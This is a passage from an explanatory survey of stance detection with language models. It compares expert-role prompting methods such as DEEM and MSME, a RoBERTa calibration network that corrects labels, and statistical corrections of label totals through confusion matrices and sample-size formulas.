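COLA needs seven separate queries, whereas solo performance prompting puts all the roles into one response (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023, *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*). The model first names the participants a task needs, always including a leader called "AI Assistant." The participants share what they know, the leader drafts an answer, and the others criticize it until they are satisfied.

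The method helped GPT-4 write stories around trivia answers, play a word-guessing game and solve logic puzzles. Its accuracy on the puzzles rose from 57.7% to 68.3%. The method didn't help GPT-3.5-turbo or Llama2-13b-chat, and its developers concluded that only GPT-4 was capable enough to benefit.

On stance detection, however, older models did seem to benefit. Wang and colleagues tested their method, DEEM, on tweets about politicians with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. It averaged 81.9, compared with 78.3 for prompting with two labelled examples. Older models may have benefited here because choosing between two or three labels is easier than writing a story around ten trivia answers.

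### How DEEM chooses its experts

In solo performance prompting, nothing checks whether the experts suit the task. DEEM uses labelled training tweets to choose them:

1. The researchers write example prompts in which three experts discuss a tweet and reach the correct label. Following this pattern, the model names experts for each remaining training tweet, writes their discussion and predicts a label. This produced more than 1,400 different experts.
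2. A filter keeps the experts that appear often and whose discussions usually end in the correct label.
3. For a new tweet, a program finds similar training tweets and takes three of the experts kept for them.
4. The model writes one discussion among these three experts and chooses a label, all in a single response.

The filter uses two formulas, in which i indexes every appearance of an expert in the training discussions. For each appearance, eᵢ is the expert's name, pᵢ is the predicted label and gᵢ is the gold label. The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

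Count(e) = Σ 1(eᵢ = e)

Acc(e) = Σ 1(eᵢ = e and pᵢ = gᵢ) / Count(e)

Suppose the model names a "Political Expert" for 400 training tweets and predicts the correct label for 280 of them, an accuracy of 70%. DEEM discards experts below 50%, so this one passes. It then ranks the remaining experts by the number of tweets they were named for and keeps roughly the top 10 to 30, which would probably include an expert this common.

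In the data, political experts were among the most frequent for every target, with accuracy between 50% and 80%. For Trump, the filter would remove the "Slang" expert for low accuracy and the "Ethanol" expert for appearing too rarely.

Each expert's accuracy measures the whole discussion rather than that expert's contribution, because all three experts share the predicted label. It also depends on how hard the tweets are. For rare experts it means very little, since an expert who appears once can only score 0% or 100%. This may be why 58% of the experts scored above 80% and 31% scored below 50%. Ranking experts by count removes most of those who scored high by chance.

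The filter has a more serious weakness on neutral text. The P-Stance training data contains only tweets that support or oppose a politician, so the filter does not penalize an expert that finds a stance in everything. If the training data for the "Political Expert" above had also included 200 neutral tweets, and the model had given all of them a stance, the expert's accuracy would have been 280/600, or 47%, and DEEM would have discarded it.

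### What might explain the better score on neutral tweets

DEEM nevertheless scored best on neutral tweets about Trump, Biden and Sanders, averaging 64.4, compared with 54.4 for StSQA. On tweets that did express a stance on these politicians, DEEM led StSQA by only 1.8 points with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and 3.6 with text-davinci-003. Some feature of DEEM or of the test therefore helped mainly with neutral tweets.

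The feature could be the discussion itself. If one expert reads a tweet as supportive and another reads it as opposed, the model may answer "neutral" as a compromise. In a test with only neutral tweets, every such compromise is correct, even when the model has misinterpreted the tweet. DEEM's high scores on opinionated tweets would rule out frequent compromises of this kind, but only if the prompt also allowed "neutral" for those tweets, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether it did.

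They did test what the roles contribute, but only on tweets judged for two politicians at once. In two versions of the prompt, they replaced the named experts with "Person A/B/C" or "Expert A/B/C." They also had the model answer three times from labelled examples and took the most common label. These are the average F1 scores for "favor" and "against":

| Prompt | Trump and Clinton | Trump and Cruz | Clinton and Sanders | Average |
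|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelled examples | 76.6 | 78.2 | 72.8 | 75.9 |
| Two labelled examples, vote of three answers | 76.3 | 80.1 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| Person A/B/C | 77.2 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 77.7 |
| Expert A/B/C | 78.6 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| DEEM's named experts | 81.7 | 80.7 | 83.5 | 82.0 |

Prompts with three anonymous people scored the same on average as a vote of three answers, and calling the people experts added only 0.3 points. Most of DEEM's advantage therefore came from the specific professions, how it selected them, or both.

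Two other methods from the same study help separate these effects. Solo performance prompting, in which the model invents named experts without filtering them, averaged 79.7 on these tweets. A prompt that describes a single expert averaged 78.9. By this comparison, named professions added 1.7 points over anonymous experts, and DEEM's use of labelled data added another 2.3, but the comparison is rough because the methods also organize the discussion differently.

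DEEM uses labelled data, which gives it an advantage over any prompt with only two examples. Raising the filter's accuracy threshold from below 30% to 50% increased the average score from about 80 to about 82. Retrieving experts for each tweet also worked better than always using the three most frequent or most accurate ones. Adding more experts didn't help, and performance fell sharply with ten or more.

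Wang and colleagues didn't test plain labelled examples, voting, anonymous roles or solo performance prompting on neutral tweets. Labelled examples alone account for much of the improvement over a direct question on opinionated tweets, and they might do the same on neutral ones. The experts' names might also matter less on neutral tweets, because professional knowledge is of little use when a tweet expresses no stance.

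Running the five prompts in the table on the same neutral tweets would show which part of DEEM helps. If "Person A/B/C" matched DEEM, the benefit would come from having several readings. Even then, using several roles could reduce the number of mistakes while the remaining ones still lean the same way.

### A hashtag read as support for Trump

An example in the DEEM paper shows how expert roles can lead a model to find a stance that the text doesn't express. A Twitter user tells Gretchen Whitmer, the Democratic governor of Michigan, that she "had better find a new job," and bets that it won't be as a doctor. The tweet ends with #Trump, and the stance target is Donald Trump.

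With solo performance prompting, the model created a "Medical Expert" who took the remark about doctors as an insult to the medical profession. The expert then suggested that the tweet was negative toward Trump, because some people blame him for the spread of the coronavirus. Nothing in the tweet supports this reasoning.

DEEM instead retrieved a "Political Expert", which identified the tweet as criticism of Whitmer's handling of the pandemic. But it also took the hashtag as a sign that the tweet's author supports the president's response. Wang and colleagues call the first expert's reading incorrect and this one much more reliable.

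The paper doesn't state the example's gold label. If the tweet comes from the released P-Stance data, the label must be "favor" or "against," and the paper's rejection of the first reading implies "favor." If the tweet comes from the paper's set of neutral tweets, both experts are wrong.

The tweet's words don't express a view of Trump, even if the gold label is "favor." People add a politician's name as a hashtag to show support, to mock, to name the subject or to reach more readers. The expert is guessing about the author. The guess is reasonable, since someone who attacks a Democratic governor and mentions Trump may well support him, but an expert who guesses this way would also label a neutral tweet with a partisan hashtag as supportive. DEEM's filter favors such experts because their guesses are often right on tweets that do take a side.

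COLA encourages similar inferences. Lan and colleagues use a tweet with the hashtag #ByeByeGOP to show why a model needs to know that Trump is a Republican. The tweet's author calls for no more Republicans, so opposition to Trump follows fairly directly. The Whitmer tweet has no such statement.

A model given an expert role can also report what the role tells it to look for, even when the text doesn't contain it. *MSME* includes a "Pragmatic Expert" that looks for irony, metaphor and sarcasm. Given a Bible verse about humility, with atheism as the target, this expert reported irony and suggested that the verse might be aimed at atheists who assert their worldview. The "Label Expert" noted that the comment doesn't directly criticize atheism, but still chose "against," and so did the judge. The model added the irony and the attack on atheists, although someone who quotes the Bible may oppose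 atheism.

### Systems of 2025 and 2026

None of the later systems described here reports how many neutral texts about each target it labelled "favor" and how many "against." *MSME*, from December 2025, gives F1 for the neutral label, but only pooled over targets. Besides the pragmatic and label experts, it has a "Knowledge Expert" that selects relevant facts from web pages and a judge that combines the three experts' outputs.

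Before the experts begin, the model states what each label means for the target. If the target is a professor's dismissal over controversial remarks, for example, "favor" means that the professor deserved to be dismissed, not that the remarks were right. The label expert then divides "favor" and "against" into more specific positions but does not divide "neutral". The researchers suggest that neutral texts are then easier to recognize because they fit none of these positions.

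These are the F1 scores for "neutral" on SemEval and on comments about five Chinese news events from Weibo:

| Version | SemEval | Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 46.7 | 38.1 |
| Background and spelled-out labels, no experts | 52.3 | 45.2 |
| Label expert alone | 59.7 | 52.9 |
| All three experts and the judge | 60.5 | 54.6 |

On SemEval, the full system improved on the plain question by 13.8 points, and the label expert alone improved on it by 13.0. For neutral text, clearer labels and background thus seem to have helped much more than additional experts did. Clinton, the only politician among the five SemEval targets, accounts for about a third of the neutral tweets, so the pooled score doesn't show whether the system improved as much for her as for the other targets.

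The judge scored only slightly higher than a simple vote. The majority label of the three experts gave a standard score of 74.1 on SemEval and 83.9 on P-Stance, compared with 74.7 and 85.1 with the judge. Putting all the roles and the decision into one prompt lowered the scores to 71.8 and 79.8. The P-Stance score was then barely better than with no experts (79.2), which suggests that the roles work best in separate queries. DEEM did well with a single response, but it used labelled training tweets.

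A different approach is to check one answer from many angles. In *MPVStance*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model label a text, ask eleven kinds of question about its answer, look up evidence and revise the label. The questions cover factual accuracy, logic, sentiment, expert opinion and neutrality, among other things.

The paper describes the neutrality check as catching answers that are wrongly neutral, but the question in its appendix prompt is whether the answer stays neutral when the tweet requires it. In the worked example, a tweet says there are more pressing issues than climate change, and the system corrects a missed stance by changing the label from "neutral" to "against." The paper gives no example of a label being corrected to "neutral," and its scores for individual SemEval targets leave out the neutral label.

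Its tests also show that an irrelevant perspective can be worse than none. With Mistral-7B, removing the questions lowered the average SemEval score by about 3 points, while replacing them with unrelated ones, such as one about a capital city's population, lowered it by 6 to 7 points. The "Medical Expert" in the Whitmer example may have done harm in the same way, by giving the model something irrelevant to reason about.

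*MM-StanceDet* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the design of analysts, advocates and a judge to posts that combine text and images. One analyst reads the text, another studies the image and a third looks for conflicts between them. Advocates for support, opposition and neutrality then debate for three rounds, and the judge looks for flaws in their arguments before choosing a stance.

Lu and colleagues report separate results for Trump and Biden, using F1 averaged over all three labels. With labelled examples about the same politician available, the system scored 70.1 on Trump and 73.7 on Biden. GPT-4 Vision, answering in a single step, scored 70.5 and 72.8. On politicians absent from the labelled examples, the system scored 67.2 and 71.0, and GPT-4 Vision scored 72.7 and 71.3. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the roles, because the system runs on a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini.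 But it gives no sign that a debate makes a model better at judging stance toward these two politicians. The neutral label counts for only a third of each score, so the average could hide a weakness on neutral posts.

An advocate must also argue for its label even when there is no evidence for it, whereas the verifier in *B-CARE* rates the evidence for each label and can give a zero. *B-CARE* also tested the verifier when it was shown which label another model had chosen. This made it worse at detecting that model's errors in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. On average, the chance of ranking a wrong answer as riskier than a correct one fell from 73.5% to 71.0%. An advocate's prompt goes further by telling the model which label to defend. None of these studies compares advocates with a verifier of this kind on neutral text.

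## Correcting labels after the model has answered

Researchers can also leave the prompt unchanged and correct the model's answers. They can train a second model to revise each label, or keep the labels and correct the totals calculated from them. Correcting the totals is enough if they only want to know what share of posts support a politician. Both approaches need texts that people have labelled.

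### A trained model that revises each label

Li and colleagues built a system called FACTUAL to reduce the biases they had measured in GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. FACTUAL leaves the language model unchanged, so it works with models that researchers can reach only through a company's interface. The language model first answers the worked-example prompt with a label and a rationale. RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, then reads the text, the label and the rationale, and outputs a corrected label. Li and colleagues call this second model the calibration network and train it on gold labels.

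They also had GPT-3.5 write two kinds of altered training examples:

- **Reworded examples** express the same stance in different words and with different emotions. GPT-3.5 also rephrases the target. The gold label stays the same, so the network should learn to ignore tone and wording.
- **Reversed examples** change as little of the text as possible while reversing its stance. "Biden's plan will help families," for instance, might become "Biden's plan will hurt families." The network should learn which words determine the stance.

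Neither kind directly addresses a preference between politicians. A rephrased target keeps its meaning, so "Donald Trump" might become "the 45th president" but not "Joe Biden." Reversal also has no obvious meaning for a neutral text, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they handled such texts. Human reviewers judged that about 89% of the reversed examples met the instructions.

The next table gives SemEval results for targets that also appeared in the network's training data. F1 is the standard SemEval score, and a lower Bias-TPB means recall is more even across the labels.

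| Version | GPT-3.5: F1 | GPT-3.5: Bias-TPB | LLaMA-2: F1 | LLaMA-2: Bias-TPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no network | 73.32 | 13.47 | 67.96 | 27.56 |
| Network, no altered examples | 70.39 | 11.83 | 71.61 | 12.07 |
| Network, reversed examples only | 74.08 | 11.80 | 71.29 | 13.25 |
| Network, reworded examples only | 71.71 | 10.21 | 69.39 | 14.82 |
| Full FACTUAL | 76.16 | 7.74 | 73.82 | 5.52 |

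FACTUAL had the highest F1 and the lowest Bias-TPB for both models. For LLaMA-2, Bias-TPB fell from 27.56 with worked examples to 5.52 with FACTUAL. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because adding the worked examples had raised Bias-TPB from 17.59 with the plain prompt. FACTUAL's score was still about two-thirds lower than the plain prompt's.

On P-Stance, Bias-TPB fell from 6.61 to 3.38 for GPT-3.5 and from 11.57 to 2.81 for LLaMA-2. The average gap between recall for "favor" and recall for "against" therefore shrank from 13 points to 7 for GPT-3.5 and from 23 points to 6 for LLaMA-2. Li and colleagues don't give the corrected gaps for each politician, so it isn't clear how much of the large gap for Trump remained.

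They conclude that the reworded examples mainly reduce bias and the reversed ones mainly improve accuracy. The LLaMA-2 results don't fit this well. Its Bias-TPB was higher without the reversed examples (14.82) than without the reworded ones (13.25), and either kind alone did worse than no altered examples. The corresponding table for P-Stance repeats the SemEval numbers, so there is no evidence of which kind helps with Trump, Biden and Sanders.

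### Removing a bias or learning the task

Li and colleagues describe the language model's answer as an unbiased answer distorted by a bias, and the network as an estimate of the reverse distortion. But the training only rewards correct labels, and the network also receives the text, so it could learn to classify stance by itself and make little use of the language model's answer. Bias-TPB could decrease whether the network does this or reverses the distortion.

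The difference matters for a politician who isn't in the training data. A network that had learned to undo a general bias should still help, while one that had learned how people write about particular targets might not. Li and colleagues tested this by training on some targets and measuring F1 on others:

| Dataset and model | Worked examples, no network | Network, no altered examples | Full FACTUAL |
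|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval: GPT-3.5 | 71.54 | 61.39 | 72.52 |
| SemEval: LLaMA-2 | 65.11 | 59.81 | 69.56 |
| P-Stance: GPT-3.5 | 82.15 | 79.11 | 83.76 |
| P-Stance: LLaMA-2 | 80.40 | 79.35 | 80.94 |
| VAST: GPT-3.5 | 70.14 | 77.50 | 79.98 |
| VAST: LLaMA-2 | 67.28 | 76.61 | 79.62 |

Without altered examples, the network made the labels worse on SemEval and P-Stance by up to 10 points, apparently because it had learned patterns specific to its training targets. The full system did better than using no network in every row of the results, but for GPT-3.5 on SemEval the gain was only one point, and F1 fell on two of the six targets, abortion and climate change.

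The results on familiar targets also suggest that some of the benefit came from learning the task. Without altered examples, the network lowered GPT-3.5's average F1 on SemEval by 2.9 points, entirely because F1 on climate change fell from 78.35 to 62.93. SemEval has only 26 tweets that oppose this target, 11 of them in the test set. Reversing some of the 335 favorable tweets would have given the network many more examples of opposition. With altered examples, F1 on climate change rose to 80.05.

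However, the network can't be relying on the text alone, because RoBERTa without a language model's answer averaged 58.71 on SemEval's familiar targets and 33.37 on unseen ones, far below FACTUAL. Learning the task doesn't necessarily lower Bias-TPB. A smaller LLaMA-2 model that Li and colleagues trained directly on the gold labels reached an F1 of 72.67, close to FACTUAL's 73.82, but its Bias-TPB was 25.09.

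Training a RoBERTa model on the original and altered texts, without the language model's answers, would help distinguish between the explanations, but Li and colleagues report no such test. They also give no Bias-TPB for unseen targets on SemEval or P-Stance, and they don't calculate the VAST value by target. A name-swap test of the corrected labels would be more direct.

The network could even introduce a bias. SemEval has 565 tweets against Clinton and 163 in favor of her, so a network trained on them might become too likely to label tweets about her as "against".

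### Correcting the totals

*Stance Quantification* (Küçük, 2021) defines the task of estimating what percentages of a set of texts favor a target, oppose it, or do neither. A researcher who knows how often each kind of labeling error occurs can estimate these percentages without correcting individual labels.

The error rates come from a hand-labelled sample. They form a confusion matrix, M, in which each column gives the shares of texts with one gold label that the model labels "favor," "against" and "neutral." If t is the list of true shares and o is the list of shares the model reports, then

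o = M × t, so t = M⁻¹ × o

Inverting the matrix means solving three equations for the three true shares. Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts about politician A. It recognizes every post that takes a side, but calls half of the neutral posts favorable. It reports 50% favor, 30% against and 20% neutral. The equations are:

- reported favor: 0.50 = favor + 0.5 × neutral
- reported against: 0.30 = against
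- reported neutral: 0.20 = 0.5 × neutral

The true shares are therefore 40% neutral, 30% "favor" and 30% "against". The apparent 20-point lead of "favor" over "against" came entirely from mislabelled neutral posts. This correction leaves the text unchanged, unlike replacing the politician's name before labelling.

Corrections of this size occur in practice. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) reports that a model found signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of 2,977 police incident logs. After people reviewed 250 segments of the logs, the estimate fell to 22.9%, with a 95% interval of 19.4% to 26.7%.

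That study used a different calculation, based on how often each model label was right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this approach gives biased results if the hand-labelled sample has a different mix of true labels from the full collection. Inverting the confusion matrix avoids this problem. It requires only that the model mislabels each kind of text at the same rates in the sample as in the full collection, so researchers can include extra neutral texts in the sample.

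Even this assumption can fail. Oded (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, trained a small classifier on labels from GPT-4o mini and applied it to 2.7 million Reddit comments about the war in Gaza. On 1,057 hand-labelled comments, the classifier labelled 12.9% of the pro-Israel ones as pro-Palestinian, but only 6.5% of the pro-Palestinian ones as pro-Israel. Oded corrected comparisons between the two sides by inverting the confusion matrix for them. This widened the gap in average Reddit score, for example, from 5.26 to 6.78 points.

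Oded warns that the error rates may have changed over the 20 months of comments, and that highly toxic or sarcastic comments may be harder to classify. The published stance totals, 16.3% pro-Israel and 15.1% pro-Palestinian, are uncorrected, and they are so close that unequal errors could easily change which side appears larger.

### Why each politician needs a separate correction

Now suppose the same model also labels 1,000 posts about politician B, and again the true shares are 30% favor, 30% against and 40% neutral. This time it calls half of the neutral posts hostile. A researcher who combines the hand-labelled posts about both politicians, in equal numbers, will find that the model calls 25% of neutral posts favorable and 25% hostile. Using these combined rates for both politicians gives the following results:

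| Estimate | Favor | Against | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares for A and for B | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| A: model's labels | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B: model's labels | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| A: corrected with combined rates | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| B: corrected with combined rates | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| A and B: each corrected with its own rates | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The combined correction fixes the neutral share but does not change A's false 20-point lead or B's false 20-point deficit. The average across the two politicians is correct in every column, so someone who checked only the overall totals would miss the problem.

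Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a general formula for the error in such comparisons. For each group, let p be the true share with a given label, α the share of other texts that wrongly receive the label, and β the share of texts that wrongly don't receive it:

b = α(1 − p) − βp

The reported difference between two groups is off by the difference between their values of b. In the example, b for "favor" is 20 points for A and zero for B, so the model's labels show a 20-point difference in support that doesn't exist.

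Errors can distort a comparison even when the error rates are the same for both politicians. If α and β are both 10% for two politicians with true support of 20% and 60%, measured support will be 26% and 58%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 32. A combined correction would work here because the two politicians share the same error rates.

Crayton found unequal errors in an automatic scorer that checked whether models made false claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting the models. With only 48 answers for each prompt, these differences could be due to chance. In a larger test on matched questions, the difference between two prompts was 9.3 points using the scorer's labels and 2.3 points using the reference labels, which came from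 another language model.

### How many texts to label by hand

A correction is only as precise as the estimated error rates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for one label, such as "favor," when the model has labelled a very large number of texts:

variance = [(1 − p)² × s(1 − s) / m₀ + p² × r(1 − r) / m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

Here p is the corrected share of favorable texts, r is the model's recall for them, and s is the share of other texts that the model doesn't label "favor." The hand-labelled sample contains m₁ favorable texts and m₀ others. The 95% margin is again 1.96 × √variance.

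If r is 90%, s is 70% and half of the texts are favorable, 200 hand-labelled texts give a margin of error of about 9 points. With 200 texts for each of two politicians, the difference in their support has a margin of about 13 points. Reducing that margin to 10 points takes about 320 texts per politician, and reducing it to 5 takes about 1,280.

Small samples can make a correction nearly useless. Crayton corrected a difference of 11.3 points using 48 labelled answers for each prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

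Researchers can sometimes do better by ignoring the model and calculating the share from the human labels alone. In the example above, 200 randomly chosen texts would give a margin of error of about 7 points instead of 9. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that when half of the texts are favorable and r equals s, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to be more precise than the human labels alone. They tested seven models on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and none met the condition for the correction to be more precise, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark. Stance detection may be easier or harder than these tasks, so researchers need to check the model's error rates on their own texts.

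The sample must also represent the texts being counted. The verifier in *B-CARE* can direct human reviewers to labels likely to be wrong, but those labels can't be used to estimate overall error rates because they overrepresent difficult texts. In Crayton's test, the scorer's precision for one prompt was 67% in a sample with many difficult cases and 96% in a representative one.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends hand-labelling enough texts from every subgroup that researchers plan to compare. It also advises against using these texts as examples in the prompt, since that would make the model look more accurate than it is.

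Assumptions about the errors can't replace this work. Some statistical corrections require equal numbers of false positives and misses, but *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a language model that made about 300 false positives and 2,600 misses.

Rare stances need particular care because a few false positives can outnumber the real cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and a model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged content is harmless.

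### False conclusions from model labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to the wrong research conclusion. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks, including stance detection, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. For example, they tested whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely than others to describe content moderation as a problem. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

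GPT-4o, the best model, had an error rate of 31%, and the smallest models had error rates of about 50%. These rates give equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. GPT-4o found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

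High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 93% but led to wrong conclusions half the time. Researchers could also easily produce a desired result by choosing a favorable combination. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference.

Labelling more texts with the model reduces chance error but not bias. With 10,000 posts about each of two politicians, a difference of 1.4 points in support is enough to be statistically significant. A model could easily create a difference that large by reading neutral posts about one politician slightly more favorably than neutral posts about the other.

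Baumann and colleagues also tested whether human labels could prevent false conclusions. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels raised it to at least 30%. Statistical corrections lowered it, in one case to the intended 5%. But with these corrections, the tests missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than with uncorrected labels. Using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall rate of wrong conclusions to about 20%, the best result on average.

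These figures don't directly give the sample size needed to compare politicians, because Baumann and colleagues compared groups of texts on the same question, whereas a test for target preference compares stances toward different people. They also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which probably excluded many of the borderline neutral texts where stance bias is most likely to appear.
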